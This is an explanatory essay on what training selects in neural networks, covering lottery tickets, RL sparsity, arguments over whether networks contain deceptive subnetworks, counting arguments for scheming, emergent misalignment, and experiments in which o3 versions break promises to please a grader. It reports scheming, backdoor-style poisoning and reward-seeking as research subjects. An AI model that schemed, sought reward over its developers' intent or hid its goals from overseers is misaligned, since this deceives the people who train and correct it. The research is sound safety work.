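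The argument for why such subnetworks exist is that a large network contains so many subnetworks that at least one is likely to be good enough. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. A network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks, so S grows exponentially with N. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.

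Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) that, for any target network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's on every input of bounded size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with 1/ε.

The proof approximates each target weight with products of random weights. Suppose the target multiplies an input by 0.3. In the random network, the input can pass through a hidden unit, which multiplies it by one random weight on the way in and another on the way out. If both weights are uniform between −1 and 1, about one unit in 170 has two positive weights whose product is within 0.01 of 0.3. With 2,000 units, the chance that none qualifies is about 6 in a million. Such a unit handles positive inputs, and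 a second one, with two negative weights, handles negative inputs. Pruning keeps these two units and deletes the rest. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proof to transformers.

The theorem covers every bounded target, including networks that give wrong answers. A random network contains a good classifier only in the sense that someone could choose a mask that produces one, and choosing the mask takes the place of training. Choosing it can also be just as difficult as training. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every dataset.

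### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the original hypothesis holds broadly but that finding tickets before training remains impractical. It quotes Frankle advising against lottery tickets as a research area. But the idea has returned in work on how a language model changes during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good outputs.

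Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In two cases, they retrained the starting model, updating only the parameters that had changed in the first run. The resulting model performed at least as well as the one from the first run, and every parameter was within 0.0001 of its value in that model. Unlike Frankle and Carbin, they started from a pretrained model and froze the other parameters instead of deleting them.

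Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that repeating the training in 32-bit precision gave the same performance with no sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of parameters receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but rounding erases about 99% of the resulting changes. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs roughly 13 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

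Rounding does not explain which weights visibly change. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models that other developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. In the layer examined, of the weights changed by at least one of two runs, typically 55% to 60% were changed by both, against 37% to 47% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different reinforcement learning runs do not move the weights in a common direction, so changing the same weights does not amount to finding the same solution.

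Training other weights could also work. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of a model's parameters, with a learning rate 100 times higher than for the full model. They tried 20 random selections on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all matched or beat full training on mathematics and sorting tasks. Any two selections had almost no parameters in common, so reinforcement learning does not depend on one special subnetwork, at least in these small models. Performance collapsed only when they trained about 0.01% of the parameters or fewer.

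*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports a related result for whole models. A substantial fraction of small random changes to the weights of a large, well-pretrained model make it better at some particular task. Such improvements are very rare around small models. Sampling many random changes, keeping the best and having the resulting models vote was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that a random network also has many such specialized models near it.

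### Does a random network already contain a deceptive agent?

In 2021 the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that it does. "Deceptive" here covers any system that appears aligned until an opportune moment and then behaves differently. The argument has four steps:

1. Let T be the training that developers actually carry out.
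2. Someone clever enough could design a different training process, T′, that produces the same behavior on T's examples but harmful behavior on certain others. Attackers already do something like this when they poison training data to plant a backdoor.
3. The ticket that makes T′ work is already in the network when training on T begins.
4. Training on T has no reason to reject that ticket, because it performs well on T. It may therefore produce a network that behaves as if T′ had trained it.

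The argument is a problem for safety proposals that work by induction. They assume that the network is not deceptive at the start, then try to show that training never makes it deceptive. If the randomly initialized network already contains deception, that assumption fails. Demski devised the argument to discredit one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis because he thought the conclusion was "pretty silly", but he later became less sure of that.

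Whether step 3 holds depends on the version of the hypothesis. In the original version, a ticket is a set of starting weights that trains well. The ticket for T′ would become deceptive when trained on T′, but training it on T could produce a harmless network. In the version with rewinding, the ticket does not have to be present in the random network.

The strong version of the hypothesis implies that a large enough random network contains a deceptive subnetwork before training. By the same theorem, it also contains an honest subnetwork and one that outputs only zeros. The proof requires the random network to be deeper and wider than the target network, so it does not show that an untrained network contains an agent as large as the trained model. The subnetwork behaves deceptively only after someone deletes the other weights.

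Step 4 therefore also needs the assumption that training works by selecting among behaviors already present. In the discussion below the post, Demski calls this the "ensemble learning hypothesis", the idea that a big network is a large collection of hypotheses and learning sorts through them. None of the lottery ticket experiments establishes this. Even Frankle and Carbin's untested conjecture is about weights that SGD then trains, not finished behaviors that it selects.

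Commenters on the post raised three objections, one of which was that benign tickets may outnumber deceptive ones, so the network as a whole behaves well. That is possible, but nobody has counted them, and we could conclude little from a count without knowing how training weights each ticket.

A stronger objection is that T′ may create the deception. The commenter compared this to brainwashing a person to commit murder on hearing a codeword. The "ticket" in this case is just the person, who is harmless without the brainwashing. Demski agreed that this fits the original hypothesis and would remove the worry, but thought it fitted less well with the view that training barely moves the weights. On that view, the final function is the starting one plus a combination of small changes available from the start. But the data still determine the combination, as they determine the weights in linear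 regression, so T and T′ can give different results.

The last objection was that a subnetwork can exist without gradients strengthening it. Deception improves a model's score only if the model is already fairly good at it. If a network is only slightly deceptive, a small update may improve its score while making it less deceptive. Demski accepted that this depends on the training method. Step 4 has a similar weakness. If a deceptive and an honest subnetwork give the same outputs on T, their good performance gives no reason to expect training to favor the deceptive one or to reject it.

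Demski's more modest point holds despite these objections. A proof by induction needs a starting case, and "the weights are random" is not by itself an argument that the starting network is safe. For fine-tuning, the starting case is a pretrained model that already has complex behavior, so developers would have to check that model for deception before relying on such a proof.

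## Arguments about which models training selects

Even if a network contains a deceptive subnetwork, training may never make use of it. Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that double descent tells us something about which networks training does produce. The worry was mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the one their developers intended. Hubinger sketched the argument in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019) and developed it, under the username evhub, in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019):

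1. Past the interpolation threshold, every network fits the training data perfectly. If larger ones still predict better, the improvement must come from inductive bias.
2. SGD's inductive bias is roughly a preference for simplicity.
3. So among networks that fit the same data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler.
4. Mesa-optimizers are simple, because one search procedure can replace many separate rules. Larger networks may therefore be more likely to become mesa-optimizers.

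Hubinger used "simpler" to mean having less "essential complexity," the complexity that would remain if one could ignore the noise in the weights. The word cannot mean that the weights take fewer bits to write down, since larger networks have more weights and much of their content is noise. The same preference for simplicity could also favor a simple stand-in for the intended goal over the goal itself.

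### Objections to the argument from double descent

A commenter called samsamoa objected to step 1, arguing that the peak disappears when developers stop training early, as they normally do. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments mostly support this. Hubinger accepted the point but replied that larger models still do better, partly because of better inductive bias. Samsamoa thought that capacity and inductive bias both improve smoothly with model size, with no sharp change from one to the other.

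Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, argued that larger models are more complex, so if double descent implies otherwise, something strange is happening in double descent. Shah accepted that the effect occurs in some situations but was not convinced that it occurs in most realistic ones, and expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", in which case behavior past the threshold would hardly matter.

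That prediction has held up for pretraining but not for fine-tuning on small datasets. Hubinger's post contains a partial answer: inductive bias also matters below the threshold if training is short, because the data have had little influence yet. This applies more to a brief fine-tuning run than to a pretraining run of several trillion tokens. Shah did not think the case for mesa-optimizers needed step 3, since humans are also underparameterized in this sense and still search for ways to reach their goals.

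Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, asked whether a person's mental model of a dog is simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger answered that it is probably more complicated, because the brain has learned from far more data. He said double descent definitely supports a comparison between models that fit the same dataset perfectly. Limiting the comparison to the same dataset narrows the conclusion considerably, because developers usually increase the amount of data along with model size.

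John Maxwell criticized the use of the word "simple", which in machine learning can mean either smooth or having a short description. A random walk moves in small steps but takes a long description, while a tall square wave jumps abruptly but takes a short one. The usual penalty on squared weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description. If SGD favors smooth functions, we can't infer from that whether it favors mesa-optimizers, whose supposed advantage is a short description.

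Maxwell added that even a shared preference for compressible functions would not be enough, just as seeing a cat is no reason to expect a dog, although both are mammals. Hubinger did not reply to Maxwell in the thread. Lotfi and colleagues later found that larger networks compress further, which gives step 3 some support in the sense Maxwell wanted, at least for image classifiers. Step 4 is still the weak one, because a program can be short without searching for anything, as a program for addition is.

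### Counting schemers

A second group of arguments concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. If a model can detect that it is in training, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to score well, so that its developers do not change that goal before it can act on it.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out two counting arguments on this basis in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. In the strict version, a model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one. In the "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer with high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training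 would avoid them. Carlsmith favors the hazy version but admits that it is "not especially principled".

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that this kind of counting argument is unsound because it would also predict that SGD selects networks that overfit, which it usually doesn't. A network that generalizes must compute something fairly specific on new inputs, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on them. By the same reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so SGD should select one of those.

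One example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits after training on 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million functions from problems to answers. Of the functions that get all 992 training problems right, only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million gets at least half of the other problems right. Choosing uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training problems would practically never produce one that can add, yet the trained network generalized to new problems.

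Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. The experimenters trained networks to fit the training data while failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing gives 50%. Many of them were close in weight space to the networks that ordinary SGD found, so SGD could have ended at a bad solution, but its networks got 98.5% right.

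The mistake, according to Belrose and Pope, is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They point to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is:

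- 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle
- 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles through it
- 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle

A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it. In May 2026 another critic of counting arguments used the paradox to draw the milder conclusion that a count gives some evidence, but describing possible minds by their goals alone may badly distort the proportions. One reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description. The critic replied that sequences producing legs would also be rare among all the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution produces legs easily.

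One could block the parallel with overfitting by applying the principle of indifference to goals but not to behavior, on the grounds that goals come first and cause behavior. Belrose and Pope reply that trained networks are unlikely to have a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal, because keeping general machinery ready for every possible goal takes a lot of resources.

They add that a system with an internal objective need not pursue that objective overall. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many operation plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that with more search, the planner would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's administrator. This is a thought experiment about a narrow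 classifier, though, and a general-purpose model trained to carry out long plans might behave differently.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions. Many different programs can compute the same function. Suppose all programs are N bits long and a function needs only L of those bits. The other bits can take any value, so about 2^(N−L) of the 2^N programs compute the function, a share of 2^(−L). Counting programs therefore favors functions with short descriptions.

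Halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length removes the prediction that networks overfit. Each of the 992 sums takes about 14.3 bits to store, so a program that memorizes them all needs about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it gets 2^13,200 times as much weight as the memorizing program. Memorizing programs can give any answers to the other problems, but this doesn't increase their total weight, because each extra bit used to specify those answers doubles the number of programs and halves the weight of each.

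An overfitting program could also be shorter than a table. For example, it could add correctly except when some condition holds. If the condition covers half of all problems, the chance that 992 random training problems all miss it is one in 2^992, so only a very contrived condition would fit the training data. But if it covers one problem in a thousand, the chance is 37%, so a short condition could miss them all. Weighting programs by length therefore explains why trained networks mostly generalize, but it does much less to rule out rare exceptions, such as a schemer misbehaving only when it has a real opportunity to gain power.

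More varied training data can distinguish between some goals. In a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right edge, and it learned to go right. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. But a capable schemer would also fetch the coin wherever it was. As Hubinger argued in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), schemers and aligned models behave alike in training, so only inductive bias can determine which one training selects.

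Weighting programs by length does not clearly favor either schemers or helpful models. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post suggested that a program with the instruction "the goal is", followed by whatever bits come next, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. But a schemer has to work out what its developers want to see as well as what it wants itself, which takes extra computation. Carlsmith considers this extra work more important than the simplicity of a schemer's goals. Another reader of the post asked what counting adds once we weight everything by simplicity. It seems to add very little, because the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the weights.

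It is also unclear whether SGD favors short programs. Belrose and Pope object that this idea comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that weights every possible program by its length and that no computer can carry out. They suggest that real networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes, and therefore against scheming, since a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. Carlsmith doubts that this counts against schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal before and after its behavior changes.

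In the 2022 talk, Hubinger cited experiments by Mingard and colleagues that make it more plausible to predict what training selects by counting weight settings. They found that SGD arrives at a given model about as often as one would draw it by picking random weights and keeping those that perform well. But Hubinger also cited copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data and then generalized very differently. If the outcome depends that much on the path training takes, counting the possible endpoints will not predict it. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the path matters little. Even on that view, it is unknown whether training favors schemers, because nobody has counted how many weight settings correspond to them.

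Carlsmith accepts that hazy counting would have given overfitting a substantial probability, and does not think this was unreasonable before the evidence came in. If a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, would not show that he avoids Chinese food. Similarly, the absence of overfitting would count against scheming only if it showed that SGD favors some property that schemers lack.

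That reply works against Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has a probability of 0.1% or less, because refuting a bad argument for scheming isn't enough to justify an estimate that low. But the reply doesn't make the strict counting argument sound. The hazy version expresses ignorance, so it gives a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't support any particular probability. A better-supported estimate would require finding out what training favors.

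### Experiments on what training selects

Experimenters can test which models training selects by fine-tuning on data that two very different models would fit equally well. For example, a model trained to write insecure code could learn to do only that, or it could become malicious in general. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after such training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, in other settings, including reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

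Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had used a 32-billion-parameter model. They also showed that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, about the smallest possible, can cause it. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

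Here training selected a much broader change than the data required. Experts surveyed before the original publication had not expected this, which is a reason to be cautious about arguments from intuition over what is "simple" for a network. One possible explanation is that a pretrained model already represents malicious characters, so becoming one takes a smaller change than learning a narrow exception. Similarly, gradient descent in linear regression ends at the solution that fits the data and is nearest to its starting point.

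Reinforcement learning allows a more exact description of selection, because each update makes some of the model's possible responses more likely and others less. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in any trait follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response, T its average over all responses, and ω the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

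ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The second term is zero if the trait is visible in the response, since a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model produces it. The new average is then E[ωs], and because ω averages 1, subtracting the old average leaves the covariance. Suppose 20% of responses show a trait. If an update multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.2 and the probability of the rest by 0.95, the covariance is 0.04 and the share rises to 24%. The trait spreads even if the reward does not depend on it, as long as it tends to occur in rewarded responses.

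This was tested on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In each run, the model trained on 1,600 questions and gave eight responses to each. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions. The sums of the covariances closely matched the measured changes.

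Because the equation is an identity, the match shows that the sampling was accurate. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast what training will favor, since calculating ω requires the updated model. But the equation does show that what matters is how common a trait already is in the model's responses and how closely it correlates with reward, not how many possible models have it. In a small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if no response showed it.

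Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test the qualitative arguments that have dominated the debate.

None of this separates two models that behave identically in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do so for reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.) A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend give the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore changed what the model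 believed about the grader:

1. They took two copies of a model.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that could only be completed by breaking an explicit promise, and compared how often each broke it.

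They put the beliefs into the weights because a model that read such claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
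|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later models simply absorbed the documents better. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

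This is much better evidence about selection than double descent or a count of functions, because it follows one disposition through training and tests it in cases where the alternatives would produce different behavior. It still does not measure scheming. A model may seek reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and only a model that does the latter is a schemer. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both.

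The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The variety of training tasks could matter. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there, whereas reasoning about the grader can be reinforced everywhere. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick is reinforced by 10 updates, and the general strategy can be reinforced by all 1,000. With enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant in the toy model even if it starts out very rare. It is unknown whether this explains the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, since the two models differ in many other ways.
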